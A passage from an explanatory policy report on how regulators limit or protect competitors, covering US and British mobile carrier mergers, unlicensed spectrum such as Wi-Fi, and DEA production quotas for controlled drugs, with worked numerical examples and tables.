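In 2014 the FCC went back to protecting smaller carriers with a fixed rule. AT&T and Verizon held most of the frequencies below 1,000 MHz, which travel farther and pass through walls better than higher ones. Before auctioning former television frequencies in the 600 MHz band, the FCC reserved up to 30 MHz in each area for companies that held less than 45 MHz of low frequencies there. When the auction ended in 2017, T-Mobile had bought about $8 billion of licenses and the satellite television company Dish about $6.2 billion. AT&T spent less than $1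 billion, and Verizon bought nothing.

### One merger stopped and another allowed

In March 2011 AT&T agreed to buy T-Mobile for $39 billion, which would have cut the number of national carriers from four to three. AT&T argued that it needed T-Mobile's spectrum to bring fast 4G service to 97 percent of Americans instead of 80 percent. According to a letter that its lawyers mistakenly made public, reaching the extra 17 percent would cost about $3.8 billion, a tenth of the merger's price. The Justice Department sued in August to block the deal, the FCC's staff also opposed it, and AT&T gave up in December.

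T-Mobile then became the industry's most aggressive competitor. In 2013 it dropped two-year contracts, and its rivals later followed. Blocking the merger probably helped customers, though T-Mobile did not recover on its own, since AT&T had to give it $3 billion in cash and a package of spectrum when the deal failed.

T-Mobile and Sprint agreed to merge in 2018, and this time the Justice Department tried to replace the lost competitor. Its 2019 settlement required the companies to sell Sprint's prepaid business, including the Boost brand, to Dish. Dish would pay a total of $5 billion for that business and Sprint's 800 MHz licenses, and could use T-Mobile's network for seven years while it built its own. Dish promised to cover 70 percent of the population with 5G service by June 2023.

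More than a dozen states sued to stop the merger anyway, arguing that it would cost customers at least $4.5 billion a year. In February 2020 a federal judge ruled for the companies. He thought that Sprint was too weak to keep competing as it had, and that Dish would become a real fourth competitor.

### Dish as the fourth carrier

Dish said it reached the 70 percent target on time, but Boost shrank from more than nine million customers when Dish bought it in 2020 to 7.5 million in early 2026. Dish also let its option on the 800 MHz licenses lapse, so it never paid most of the $5 billion. At the end of 2023 it merged with EchoStar, a satellite company under the same owner, Charlie Ergen.

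In 2024 the FCC gave EchoStar more time to build on some of its licenses. Brendan Carr, then a commissioner, opposed the extension because he thought the company was not putting its spectrum to good use. In 2025, after becoming chairman, he opened investigations into the company. Broadband Breakfast's *EchoStar, AT&T Close $23 Billion Spectrum Sale* (2026) reports that, according to EchoStar, Carr told the company to sell the licenses or risk losing them. EchoStar agreed to sell licenses to AT&T for $23 billion and to Elon Musk's SpaceX for $19.6 billion.

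The plan for a fourth network ended in 2026:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | The FCC approves the sale to AT&T |
| June | Dish Wireless, which built the network, files for bankruptcy |
| July 17 | A judge ends EchoStar's duty to run a mobile network, at the Justice Department's request |
| July 28 | The sale to AT&T closes |
| October | SpaceX agrees to buy 800 MHz licenses that once belonged to Sprint |

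Boost still exists, but it runs largely on AT&T's network. In 1992, GAO doubted that companies reselling a carrier's service would generally lower prices, because they depend on the carrier for their supply. AT&T also got 20 MHz in the 600 MHz band, part of which the FCC had reserved for AT&T's smaller rivals at auction. EchoStar hopes to sell the rest of its ground-based licenses by September 2028, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EchoStar Aiming to Sell Remaining Terrestrial Spectrum by Sept. 2028* (2026).

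SpaceX may become the fourth carrier instead. It already offers satellite connections to ordinary phones through partners that include T-Mobile, and in August 2026 it announced plans for a network of small transmitters on the ground. The 800 MHz licenses would help its signals reach inside buildings. SpaceX is buying them from Grain Management, an investment firm that acquired them from T-Mobile, and still needs the FCC's approval, according to TelecomTV's *Spectrum deal advances Starlink's 'major mobile carrier' plan*. Oberoi (2026), in *Starlink Mobile's latest move could spell trouble for the big three carriers*, puts the price of the licenses at $8 billion and reports that it is unclear how or when the ground network will take shape. AT&T's chief executive has called that network "not viable", though his company would compete with it.

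### Why a minimum is hard to keep

The model from the first section suggests one reason Dish failed. If a − c is again 12 and a network costs 8 to run however many customers it has, three firms each earn 9 before this cost and 1 after it. If a regulator brings in a fourth, each firm earns 5.76 before the cost and loses 2.24 after it. Customers benefit, because the price above unit cost falls from 3 to 2.4, but eventually one firm will leave or sell itself to a rival. The cap could stop a rival from buying too much spectrum, but it could not make a fourth network profitable.

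Nobody knows whether the American market has room for only three networks. Dish was an unusually weak test because it started with a shrinking prepaid business and had to build a network from nothing. Its spectrum licenses were also valuable even if it did not use them, so its parent, EchoStar, could collect $42.6 billion by leaving the market.

The US Justice Department's goal of keeping Dish an independent carrier also conflicted with the FCC's goal of getting spectrum into use quickly. Deadlines for building networks usually help competition because they stop companies from hoarding licenses to keep others out. But when the FCC enforced them against Dish, the weakest carrier, the quickest way to get its spectrum into use was to sell much of it to AT&T, which already had a national network.

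### Britain's path from five to three

In 2000 the British government auctioned five licenses for third-generation mobile service and reserved one for a company with no network in the country. Hutchison, a Hong Kong conglomerate, acquired the reserved license and launched a fifth carrier, Three, in 2003. Orange and T-Mobile merged their British businesses in 2010, which left four carriers. In 2016 the European Commission blocked Three from buying O2.

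Vodafone and Three announced a merger in 2023. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the British merger regulator, provisionally concluded in September 2024 that the merger would raise prices for tens of millions of customers. The companies answered that neither could afford a first-rate 5G network alone. The CMA accepted that a combined network could be better but doubted that the merged company would have enough reason to build it.

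In December 2024 the CMA allowed the merger after the companies made binding commitments. They must spend about £11 billion over eight years on an agreed network plan. For three years, they must cap certain tariffs at agreed prices and offer set terms to companies that resell mobile service. The merger took effect on May 31, 2025.

The CMA relied on promises about what the merged company would do, instead of trying to create a new fourth carrier as the Justice Department had. Such promises are easier to arrange than a new competitor but need years of supervision. The price protections end five years before the investment plan. During those years, customers will depend on competition among three carriers, and the CMA is counting on better networks to make that competition strong.

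### Prices and investment with three carriers

The most cited study of the question is *Evaluating market consolidation in mobile communications* (Genakos, Valletti and Verboven, 2018). It examines how prices and carriers' financial accounts changed as markets became more or less concentrated in 33 mostly rich countries from 2002 to 2014. It estimates that a merger that took a market from four equal carriers to three would raise customers' bills by about 16 percent and each remaining carrier's investment by about 19 percent.

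The investment figure is less favorable to mergers than it sounds. If four carriers each spend 100, they invest 400 in total, while three carriers that each spend 119 invest 357. Genakos and colleagues found no clear effect on a country's total industry investment. Fewer carriers may still get more out of the same money if they avoid building duplicate networks, but the study does not measure that benefit directly. Its estimate is also an average over many kinds of market, and real mergers rarely leave three equal companies.

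Ofcom, the British communications regulator, studied 25 countries from 2010 to 2015 and found that the kind of carrier matters as much as the number. In a 2016 paper, it estimated that removing a disruptive carrier, one that competes unusually hard on price, from a market with four would raise prices by 17 to 20 percent. T-Mobile was such a carrier after 2011. A regulator that only counts networks would not distinguish it from a fourth company that is losing customers and can't afford to cut prices.

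Studies of single mergers avoid some of the problems of comparing whole countries. Researchers working with the European Commission studied T-Mobile's 2007 purchase of Orange's Dutch business, which left the Netherlands with three carriers. Using prices in other countries as a comparison, they estimated that Dutch prices were 10 to 17 percent higher than they would have been without the merger. Some of that difference may be due to another Dutch carrier, KPN, buying a rival two years earlier.

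France moved the other way when a fourth carrier, Free, opened in 2012. The three existing carriers all launched cheap brands around the same time. Bourreau, Sun and Verboven (2021) modeled the French market in *Market Entry, Fighting Brands, and Tacit Collusion* and concluded that the three had previously held back from offering such brands, in a way that looks like tacit collusion, and that Free's entry made this restraint too costly to keep up. Customers gained more from the new choices than from the older brands' price cuts, so a study that tracked only the price of existing plans would have missed most of the benefit.

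Austria went from four carriers to three when Hutchison bought Orange's business there at the start of 2013. The Austrian competition authority later estimated that the merger raised existing customers' prices by 14 to 20 percent over the next two years. The GSMA, the carriers' trade association, found that it also brought faster data service and quicker 4G coverage. The European Commission had approved the merger on the condition that Hutchison sell network capacity to resellers. Prices fell only after a supermarket chain launched a cheap service in January 2015, two years after the merger. That service ran on T-Mobile's network, not Hutchison's, so the fall in prices is weak evidence that the Commission's condition worked.

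## What happened where anyone could use the airwaves without a license?

Mobile carriers need a license for almost every frequency they use, and the United States has ended up with three national networks. Home Wi-Fi routers, wireless headphones, baby monitors and garage door openers need no license because they use unlicensed spectrum, frequencies that anyone may use with approved equipment. These bands have not become as chaotic as radio was in 1926, mainly because the government limits what the equipment can do. This is evidence that scarcity doesn't require the government to choose who may transmit.

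### How devices share a band

Low power is the main reason unlicensed devices can share a channel without drowning each other out. In the earlier example of two radio stations, a listener needed the wanted signal to be 100 times as strong as the other. On that assumption, a laptop 10 feet from its router gets a clear signal if an equally powerful router on the same channel is at least 100 feet away. Walls shorten that distance. If the neighbor could use 100 times as much power, the neighbor's router would have to be 1,000 feet away. A power limit therefore stops the race in which each station gains by raising its power.

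Spread-spectrum signals add protection against interference. In one version, the transmitter combines each piece of data with a fast code that spreads it across a wide band. The receiver applies the same code, which reassembles the wanted signal and spreads out everything else. In the other version, the transmitter hops between channels in a pattern that the receiver knows. If each pair of devices hops together at random among 79 channels, the number that Bluetooth originally used, two pairs collide on about 1 percent of hops. With ten other pairs nearby, a pair collides with at least one of them on about 12 percent of hops. Service therefore gets worse gradually as pairs are added, and the devices can resend lost data.

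Wi-Fi devices also listen before they transmit. If the channel is busy, each one waits until it is clear, then waits a further random time so that they don't all start at once. This rule comes from the industry's own technical standard. The FCC considered requiring a sharing "etiquette" for unlicensed devices but rejected the idea more than once, according to the Benton Institute's *FCC Rejects an Unlicensed Spectrum Etiquette*.

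Unlicensed users have no rights against one another. Under Part 15 of the FCC's rules, an unlicensed device must accept any interference it receives, and its operator must stop any harmful interference it causes, even if that means switching the device off.

### Approving the equipment instead of the user

The FCC controls unlicensed use by requiring makers and importers to show that a device meets its rules before anyone uses it. *Unlicensed and Unshackled*, an FCC staff paper (Carter, Lahjouji and McNeil 2003), describes two procedures. For familiar kinds of device, the maker or importer could attest that the product met the rules. For other kinds, it had to apply for certification and supply technical details such as frequency and power, and the FCC could ask for samples to test. The FCC also let private organizations certify devices on its behalf.

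The FCC approved toy walkie-talkies instead of licensing their users, so it dealt with the companies that sought approval rather than with millions of owners, many of them children. Americans owned nearly 30 million of these radios, according to an industry estimate, but the three researchers found only ten approvals in the FCC's database, held by six companies. That is about three million radios per approval, though the search may have missed some approvals.

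Approval is a fixed compliance cost, so it adds little to the price of a popular product. If it cost $20,000, it would add less than a cent per radio for a maker selling three million, but $20 per radio for one selling a thousand. Approval gives the maker no exclusive right, and the FCC does not consider whether the market already has enough makers. The toy business may have had few suppliers for reasons unrelated to the rules.

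This approach has a weakness, since the FCC approves a device's design but the owner can alter the device afterwards. A bigger antenna or changed software can make it exceed the limits, and the owner has no license for the FCC to revoke.

### The 1985 decision

In 1938 the FCC first allowed very weak transmitters, such as wireless record players, to operate without a license. It later added rules for particular products, including garage door openers and cordless phones, usually at an industry's request. A company with a new idea had to persuade the FCC to write a rule for it.

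Marcus Spectrum Solutions' *Early Civil Spread Spectrum History* is Michael Marcus's first-hand account of how this changed. Marcus worked on protecting military radios from jamming until 1979, when the FCC's chief scientist, Stephen Lukasik, asked him which new technologies regulation was holding back. Marcus named spread spectrum, among others, and the FCC hired him. The agency then paid the research organization MITRE $55,652 for a report on the options. President Carter's FCC chairman, Charles Ferris, backed the project because he wanted to remove outdated rules, and President Reagan's chairman, Mark Fowler, continued it for much the same reason.

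Most of the industry opposed the proposal. Hewlett-Packard favored it at first but lost interest. Cordless phone makers feared that the FCC would act on it and ignore their own request for more spectrum. Lucasfilm, the maker of *Star Wars*, which had trouble transmitting the voice of the robot C-3PO, was one of the few supporters, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Triumph of Wi-Fi* (2023). Existing users of other bands did not want newcomers, so the FCC chose three bands, near 900, 2,400 and 5,800 MHz, where industrial, scientific and medical machines already operated. Microwave ovens, for example, leak energy at around 2,400 MHz.

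The FCC adopted the rule on May 9, 1985, allowing almost any use at up to one watt of power. Within six months the agency had moved Marcus to its enforcement division, where he stayed for about seven years. He blames the move on the industry's hostility. Fowler said in 2008 that the rule was one of his FCC's significant achievements, though he doubted that anyone thought so at the time.

### From the rule to Wi-Fi and Bluetooth

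The rule was not designed for wireless computer networks, and Marcus admits in *Where Did Wi-Fi and Bluetooth Come From?* (Marcus Spectrum Solutions) that he did not foresee them. European officials saw the need a few years later and planned a standard, HiperLAN, to meet it, but it never had much impact. HiperLAN may have failed for reasons unrelated to being planned, so this is only suggestive evidence that open rules work better than planned ones. Blevins, whose work The Regulatory Review discusses, objects to calling Wi-Fi a happy accident and credits the FCC with protecting and expanding unlicensed use from 1985 onwards. His account is compatible with Marcus's, because an agency can open a band deliberately without knowing what people will build there.

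Cordless phones with digital spread spectrum arrived in 1994 and 1995. Meanwhile an engineering committee, first chaired by Vic Hayes of the cash-register company NCR, was writing 802.11, the standard behind Wi-Fi. In 1994 Ericsson began the work that became Bluetooth. In 1997 the FCC opened more unlicensed spectrum around 5,000 MHz for fast data connections.

The equipment rules nearly kept Wi-Fi out. Some early spread-spectrum products saved money by leaving out most of the resistance to interference, and their competitors complained. In 1990 the FCC responded by requiring receivers that used the code method to pick out their signal at least ten times better with the code on than with it off. When a faster version of Wi-Fi appeared, people inside and outside the FCC questioned whether it passed this test, but the agency decided not to pursue the matter. Wi-Fi's backers later used the rules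 against a rival called HomeRF, which needed a rule change to raise its speed. They opposed the change for more than a year, and by then Wi-Fi had a strong position in the market. Companies can therefore still fight over entry under equipment approval, but they do so over technical definitions, and the losers are technologies more than particular firms.

### What is unlicensed spectrum worth?

No one buys an unlicensed band, so economists can't use a sale price to measure its value. They instead estimate how much users and producers gain from the devices that use it, and companies with an interest in the results have paid for or promoted much of this work.

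| Source of estimate | Value per year in the United States | Interested party |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier studies cited by Milgrom and colleagues | $16–37 billion | Google commissioned their paper |
| Consumer Electronics Association | $62 billion | It represents device makers |
| Raul Katz, for 2013 | $222 billion | Microsoft publicized the figures |
| Raul Katz, forecast for 2017 | $547 billion | Microsoft publicized the figures |

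The first row comes from *The Case for Unlicensed Spectrum* (2011) by Milgrom, Levin and Eilat, who thought the range already looked too low. The Benton Institute's *Unlicensed Spectrum*, which supports more unlicensed use, concedes that the second estimate may be somewhat overstated. Katz, a professor at Columbia University, put the contribution to national income in 2013 at only $6.7 billion, so about 97 percent of his total was benefit that national income does not record. Such benefits can be real, as when a household no longer has to run cables through its walls, but their estimated size depends heavily on what the researcher assumes people would otherwise have done.

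There is firmer evidence that exclusive licenses are valuable, because companies spend their own money on them, as AT&T did in its $23 billion purchase from EchoStar. But a license also sells for more when the buyer will have few rivals. In the model from the first section, eleven competing firms would pay nothing for their licenses, yet customers gain more than three times as much as they would from a monopolist. A high price therefore shows that a license is valuable to its holder, but an open band may be valuable even if no one would pay for a license to use it.

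In the passages that Conversable Economist's *Can Auctioning the Spectrum Go Too Far* (2011) reprints, Milgrom and colleagues mainly argue that the largest benefits will come from inventions nobody can foresee. This argument doesn't depend on any of the figures above. An inventor in an unlicensed band can bring a product to market without first negotiating with a license holder, who might refuse or demand a share of the profit. Wi-Fi fits the argument well, but it is also the example that suggested it. There may be services that nobody built in open bands because no one could be sure of a clear signal.

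### Would licensed bands have brought the same benefits?

Suppose a household gains $300 a year from Wi-Fi but could have gained $200 from a carrier's similar service on licensed frequencies. The unlicensed band then adds only $100, and an estimate that counts the full $300 is three times too high. This matters because a regulator usually has to decide who should get the next band, and the total value of the existing ones is little help in deciding that. Hazlett and Spitzer (2006) argued in *Advanced Wireless Technologies and Public Policy* that consumers overwhelmingly value additional exclusive spectrum more highly than additional unlicensed spectrum. They pointed to mobile networks, where operators share frequencies among customers more intensively than unlicensed devices do.

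The reply is that licensed and unlicensed spectrum work together, so one cannot simply replace the other. By 2017, Wi-Fi carried more than half of all internet traffic, according to an FCC commissioner. Much of that traffic would otherwise have needed cables or space on the carriers' networks. Benkler's *Open Wireless vs. Licensed Spectrum* goes further and predicts that shared bands will form the core of the wireless system, with exclusive licenses mainly for mobile uses that cannot tolerate delay. Milgrom and colleagues even thought that unlicensed bands might raise total auction revenue, according to TV Technology's *New report cites need for balance of unlicensed, licensed spectrum*. Traffic is a poor measure of value, though, since streaming a film uses far more data than making an emergency call.

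### Congestion and the case for exclusive rights

Because an open band is free to use, nobody has a reason to economize on it. For example, early cordless phones suffered from interference at 27 MHz, so the FCC gave them more room at 47 to 49 MHz, and later models moved to 900 and then 2,400 MHz.

Listening before transmitting prevents fewer collisions as more devices wait to transmit. If two waiting Wi-Fi devices each pick one of 16 delays at random, they collide about 6 percent of the time. If ten are waiting, the chance that the first to transmit will collide with another is about 28 percent. After a collision, the devices involved choose from a longer range of delays, which reduces collisions but slows everyone down.

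Hazlett (2004), in *Spectrum Tragedies*, described crowding in unlicensed bands as a tragedy of the commons, in which regulators give so many people the right to use a band that nobody can use it efficiently. He also criticized traditional licensing, arguing that its restrictions on license holders left frequencies underused. He favored exclusive rights that let the owner choose how to use the band. An owner that bears the congestion in its own band has a reason to prevent it, and can recover the cost of towers and better equipment.

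The objection is weaker at short range, since a crowded apartment building does not spoil Wi-Fi in the next town, and higher frequencies have given users more room. Exclusive rights make more sense for a national mobile network, which needs large investments and reliable coverage, than for a link across a living room. *Coase and WiFi* (2015), from the technology policy institute ITIF, adds that Coase was attacking government control of how people used frequencies, and that his reasoning supports unlicensed as well as licensed use. That seems right, because if every headphone owner had to buy rights from the neighbors, the bargaining would cost more than the market was worth.

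A harder objection to answer, made in The American Interest's *Free the Spectrum* (2017), is that regulators approve new unlicensed bands without anyone having to outbid other uses, and the choice then becomes locked in. When the FCC auctioned part of the C-band, the satellite companies using it received $9.7 billion for moving out quickly, but nobody could make a similar deal with the owners of hundreds of millions of Wi-Fi routers.

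In a 2008 FCC staff paper, *A Market-Based Approach to Establishing Licensing Rules*, Bykowsky, Olson and Sharkey explored letting bidders decide between licensed and unlicensed use. Suppose a million households would each gain $50 from an open band, and a carrier bids $30 million for exclusive use. The households would gain $50 million in total, but each knows that its own $50 will not decide the result, so it may offer nothing. Device makers could bid on the households' behalf, but a maker that paid would open the band to its competitors too. Milgrom and colleagues add that future inventors cannot bid at all.

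### Sharing at 3.5 and 6 GHz

The FCC has also tried arrangements between licensed and unlicensed use. In 2015 it opened 150 MHz of spectrum around 3.5 GHz, which Navy radars were using, to other users. The radars have first priority, followed by companies with priority licenses and then anyone with approved equipment. Each transmitter gets a list of free frequencies from an automated database. Users in the last group can use any frequency that a priority license holder leaves idle.

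The FCC first planned three-year priority licenses. Milgrom and two co-authors explained in 2017 that long licenses encourage investment but let holders demand a share of the returns from any new use, while short ones help newcomers but discourage long-term spending. The carriers wanted longer terms, and in 2018 the FCC extended the term to ten years with a right to renew, which made the priority licenses more like ordinary ones. The FCC sold the licenses in 2020 for about $4.6 billion.

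In April 2020 the FCC opened the whole 6 GHz band, from 5,925 to 7,125 MHz, to unlicensed devices. The band's 1,200 MHz is about 14 times the width of the original Wi-Fi band at 2.4 GHz. To protect the utilities and telephone companies that already had licensed links there, the FCC requires the more powerful devices to consult a database and allows ordinary low-power routers only indoors. It discourages outdoor use through the routers' design rather than home inspections. Makers may not give these routers weatherproof cases, detachable antennas or battery power. AT&T and others challenged the decision, and a federal appeals court upheld almost all of it in 2021.

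Both bands are attractive to mobile carriers. In 2024 AT&T proposed moving the shared users of 3.5 GHz to lower frequencies and auctioning the band for full-power networks. Cable companies and small internet providers, which had built equipment for the band, objected. The 2025 budget law requires the FCC to auction 800 MHz of spectrum by September 2034. It exempts neither band, although the House version would have protected 6 GHz.

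So far the FCC has looked elsewhere for spectrum to auction. It will auction 160 MHz of the upper C-band in 2027, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC to Vote on Upper C-band Auction Rules in July* (2026). Keith (2026), in *FCC Adviser Says More Spectrum Auction NPRMs Coming Soon*, lists three more targets for that year, totaling 395 MHz. One of them begins at 7,125 MHz, where the unlicensed 6 GHz band ends. If all four auctions go ahead in full, the FCC will still need another 245 MHz. Britain's regulator, Ofcom, is trying to divide the upper part of the 6 GHz band between mobile networks and Wi-Fi, according to Blackman (2026), in *Spectrum supercycle*. That division will be harder to reverse once people own routers that use the band.

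## How do drug quotas hold manufacturers to a small number?

The DEA approves each manufacturer of the most restricted drugs, can refuse an applicant because there are already enough manufacturers, and decides how much each may make in a year. When drug companies have fought over the power to refuse, newcomers have usually won approval. The yearly quotas do more to protect established manufacturers, because they tie what a company may produce to what it has already sold.

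### The number test in section 823

The number test for drugs is in section 823(a)(1) of Title 21 of the U.S. Code, part of the Controlled Substances Act of 1970. It requires the DEA to limit the bulk manufacture of schedule I and II drugs to a number of plants that can supply the country under competitive conditions. Bulk manufacture means making the active ingredient before another factory turns it into tablets or vials. Importers face the same test because section 958 uses the factors in section 823(a) (PolicyRisk, *Title 21, §958*).

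DEA regulations allow the agency to register more plants than the country needs, but there are still few bulk makers. The DEA (2023) counted fewer than ten companies registered to buy narcotic raw materials, such as opium and concentrated poppy straw, for processing into schedule II drugs. One reason is that the market is small. In 2026 the national limit was 1,949 kilograms for hydromorphone, a strong hospital painkiller, and 731 kilograms for fentanyl. A few plants can make that much, and each must pay for secure storage and detailed records no matter how little it produces.

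Companies that make finished medicines are more numerous. Brookings (2026), a Washington policy institute, estimates that there are more than 350 pairings of a manufacturer with a schedule II drug on the market. The quotas cover these companies, but the number test covers only those that also make the active ingredient.

### Three kinds of quota

The aggregate production quota is the yearly national total for a substance, measured by weight, and a manufacturing quota is one bulk maker's share of that total. In setting a company's quota, the DEA must consider the company's current sales, the national sales trend, the company's inventory and production cycle, the supply of raw materials, and emergencies such as strikes and fires, according to OpenJurist's *21 U.S.C. § 826*.

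Any company that buys a controlled ingredient to process or package also needs a procurement quota, which limits its purchases. The DEA created this third quota by regulation. The seller must see certification of the buyer's quota before filling an order.

These quotas apply at every stage of production. To make hydromorphone, for example, one factory extracts a chemical called oripavine from poppy straw, a second converts the oripavine into hydromorphone, and a third puts the hydromorphone into vials. The second factory needs one quota to buy oripavine (a procurement quota) and another to make hydromorphone (a manufacturing quota). A newcomer that only fills vials needs its own procurement quota and a supplier with enough manufacturing quota to serve it. An approved factory can therefore be unable to produce anything because it or its supplier lacks quota.

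Section 826(d) bases a new manufacturer's quota on its expected needs, so having no past sales does not disqualify it, but the quota still comes out of the national total.

### Sharing out the oxycodone quota

The DEA's *Established Aggregate Production Quotas for Schedule I and II Controlled Substances* (2026) set that year's limit on oxycodone for sale at 50,237,652 grams. That is enough for about 5.6 billion 10-milligram tablets, though some of the oxycodone is for export and reserve stocks. The DEA treats company shares as confidential, so the four companies below are invented.

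Suppose A, B and C each ask to make as much as they sold last year, and D, a newcomer, asks for 3,000 kilograms. The requests total 53,000 kilograms, so the DEA cuts each by about 5 percent to fit the national limit. The last two columns show how much stock each company may hold under the DEA's inventory rule, which sets a bulk maker's allowance at 40 percent of the average of last year's shipments and this year's expected shipments. The table assumes each company ships its full quota.

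| Company | Sold last year (kg) | Request (kg) | Quota (kg) | Stock allowed (kg) | Stock allowed, in months of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25,000 | 25,000 | 23,697 | 9,739 | 4.9 |
| B | 15,000 | 15,000 | 14,218 | 5,844 | 4.9 |
| C | 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,479 | 3,896 | 4.9 |
| D | 0 | 3,000 | 2,844 | 569 | 2.4 |

D's entry reduces the other three companies' combined quota by 2,606 kilograms, so each has a reason to oppose it. In most markets a newcomer can win customers by charging less, but D can't sell more than 2,844 kilograms this year even if it halves its price. A, B and C therefore have less reason to lower their own prices.

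The inventory rule also hurts D, which may hold only half as much stock as the others relative to its output because it sold nothing last year. A batch of active ingredient usually takes three to four months to make, and material still in production counts as inventory. If D makes its yearly quota in four batches, each batch weighs 711 kilograms, more than its allowance of 569. The DEA suspends further quota only when stock passes 55 percent of average shipments, or 782 kilograms for D, and it can waive the limit in a shortage. Even so, D would have almost nothing in reserve if a batch failed.

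D would do worse if it applied midyear, after the DEA had given out the full 50,238 kilograms. The agency would usually have to raise the national limit first, which requires public notice and a comment period and can take months.

### What the drug treaty requires

The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, a 1961 United Nations treaty, has bound the United States since 1967. Each year, member countries estimate how much of each drug they will need and send the estimates to the International Narcotics Control Board, which monitors compliance with the treaty. They later report what they made, used, traded and held in stock. According to the DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026), members must also license manufacturers and give them quotas to prevent excess production.

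The treaty does not set how many manufacturers a country may have, and countries carry out their duties in different ways. Brookings reports that Canada and Britain give the main responsibility for medical use to health authorities and rely more on supervising prescriptions and pharmacies than on tight national ceilings. The United States could have done something similar. In the early 1960s an advisory commission under President Kennedy recommended giving authority over medically useful controlled drugs to the federal health department, but Congress gave it to the Attorney General in 1970.

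A separate American rule limits where manufacturers can get the raw material for opioids. At least 80 percent of imports, measured by morphine content, must come from India and Turkey, the traditional suppliers, and the rest from a short list of countries that includes Australia and France. The rule stops a newcomer from gaining an advantage by buying most of its poppy material from a cheaper grower elsewhere, but it does not cap the number of American manufacturers.

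### When established makers objected

When a company applies to make a restricted drug in bulk, the DEA publishes the application and invites comments, so its future competitors learn of it. In November 2025, for example, Janssen applied to make methylphenidate, the active ingredient of Ritalin, at a plant in Georgia. Anyone could object until February 17, 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Janssen Pharma Applies for Bulk Controlled Substance Production* (2025). The DEA must also give a drug's existing bulk makers an opportunity for a hearing before it registers another bulk maker to import that drug.

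Established companies have taken three such disputes to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., and lost each time. In 1998 the court let the DEA register Mallinckrodt to make methylphenidate over the objections of MD Pharmaceutical, which already made it. In 2004 it rejected a challenge by Noramco, a leading opioid maker, to a competitor's registration to import narcotic raw material. In 2007 it rejected a similar challenge by Penick to Chattem Chemicals' registration.

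The number test therefore let established makers delay a rival but not reliably keep it out. These cases can't show how many companies never applied because they expected a long fight, or how many withdrew. But the DEA sided with the newcomer each time, so it was not simply protecting the companies it already supervised.

### A single grower of research cannabis

The limit on the number of producers was much stricter for cannabis. From 1968 the University of Mississippi was the only institution with federal permission to grow it for research, under a contract with the National Institute on Drug Abuse. In 2001 Lyle Craker, a plant scientist at the University of Massachusetts, applied to become a second grower. A DEA administrative law judge recommended approval in 2007, but the agency refused in 2009, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2013.

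The DEA reasoned that the existing supply was adequate, and that competition was too, because other growers could bid for the institute's contract when it came up for renewal. But the bidders were competing to become the only supplier, and researchers who disliked the winner's cannabis had no other source. The DEA had avoided this reading of the law in the disputes over commercial drugs, where it let in companies whose output the country probably did not need.

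The Single Convention has stricter rules for cannabis than for most drugs. A government must designate the land where it grows, limit each grower's yearly output, buy the harvest and control the wholesale trade. In 2018 the Justice Department's lawyers advised on how the treaty applies to licensing growers, and in December 2020 the DEA issued rules under which it buys the crops itself. The treaty requires a single buyer, but that buyer can deal with many growers, and the DEA began registering more of them in 2021.

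Some applicants still failed. A subsidiary of MMJ International Holdings, which develops cannabis-based medicines, applied in December 2018, and its application was dismissed after inspections and hearings, according to the company's *The 800-Pound Gorilla in the Room* (2026). MMJ is suing the government over its newer cannabis rules, so it is not a neutral source on how the DEA treats applicants.

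Forty states had legalized medical cannabis and licensed their own growers, who were breaking federal law. On April 28, 2026, the Justice Department moved cannabis covered by a state medical license to schedule III, along with federally approved medicines that contain cannabis, and opened a faster route to federal registration. The limit on the number of manufacturers in section 823(a) covers only schedules I and II, so it no longer applies to these growers. According to FDA Law Blog, other bulk cannabis remains in schedule I and is subject to quotas and government purchase.

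The treaty still requires the DEA to limit output. In November 2026 the DEA said it was working out quotas for the cannabis now in schedule III, but gave no figures. It will have to estimate medical demand in markets that grew up under dozens of state systems. If the quota is lower than what licensed growers already produce, it could force some of them out even though the number test no longer applies.

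### Stimulant shortages since 2022

A shortage of Adderall, a drug for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), began in 2022 after prescriptions rose steadily and an important factory had manufacturing problems. Doctors switched patients to methylphenidate and to lisdexamfetamine, the active ingredient of Vyvanse, and those drugs soon ran short too. The DEA had set quotas for the substitutes without allowing for this extra demand.

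The DEA and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines and tracks shortages, pointed out that manufacturers had used only about 70 percent of their amphetamine quota in 2022. That is good evidence that the national limit was high enough that year, but it doesn't show that the companies able to make more were allowed to. A company whose factory has stopped production may keep its unused quota, and the DEA has generally held that it cannot take quota away from a company that is obeying the rules, so it waits for the company to give the quota up.

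Companies have a reason not to give up unused quota. The DEA considers past production and sales when it sets future shares, so a company that surrenders quota may get less the next year and lose sales to a rival. Brookings argues that the DEA may also hesitate to give other manufacturers much more while the first company still holds unused quota. This can keep rivals out even if the company is only holding its quota in the hope that its factory will reopen soon.

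Vyvanse suggests how much an established maker can gain from quotas. When a widely used drug of this type loses exclusivity, the original brand's sales usually fall by 75 to 85 percent within six months. Vyvanse lost exclusivity in August 2023, and several generic makers sought quota to buy its active ingredient, but brand sales declined only modestly. Brookings infers that the DEA gave quota to the brand instead of the newcomers. That is plausible, but production trouble at the generic companies would have had a similar effect on sales, and outsiders can't check the quotas.

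In 2012, Congress created a faster way to respond to shortages. If the FDA lists a schedule II drug as being in shortage, its manufacturer can ask for more quota, and the DEA must raise the limits as needed or explain within 30 days why it will not. The table shows some of the increases since the stimulant shortage began.

| Date | Drug | Change in the national limit |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Methylphenidate | From 41,800 to 53,283 kg |
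| October 2025 | d-Amphetamine, the main ingredient of Adderall | From 21,200 to 26,500 kg |
| November 10, 2026 | Two amphetamine quotas, methylphenidate and hydromorphone | Increases for the current year |

The first figures come from Dresden Enterprise's *DEA Increases Production Quota to Manufacture Medication to Treat Attention Deficit Disorder* (2023), the second from Filter's *DEA Raises Adderall Production Quotas for the First Time* (2025), and the last from PolicyRisk's *DEA Eyes Siegfried USA for Bulk Controlled Drug Production*. All three changes came in the last months of the year. Quotas expire on December 31, and a batch of active ingredient takes at least three months to make, so a late increase mainly helps companies that already have the ingredient or have started making it.

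The DEA denied in 2025 that demand for ADHD drugs exceeded its limits, and said the October increase was for developing new products. It also says that shortages often have causes outside its control, such as quality problems, processing delays and discontinued drugs. The factory trouble behind the Adderall shortage fits that description. Quotas probably did not start the shortage, but they made it harder for other companies to replace the lost supply.

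### Late quotas and hospital painkillers

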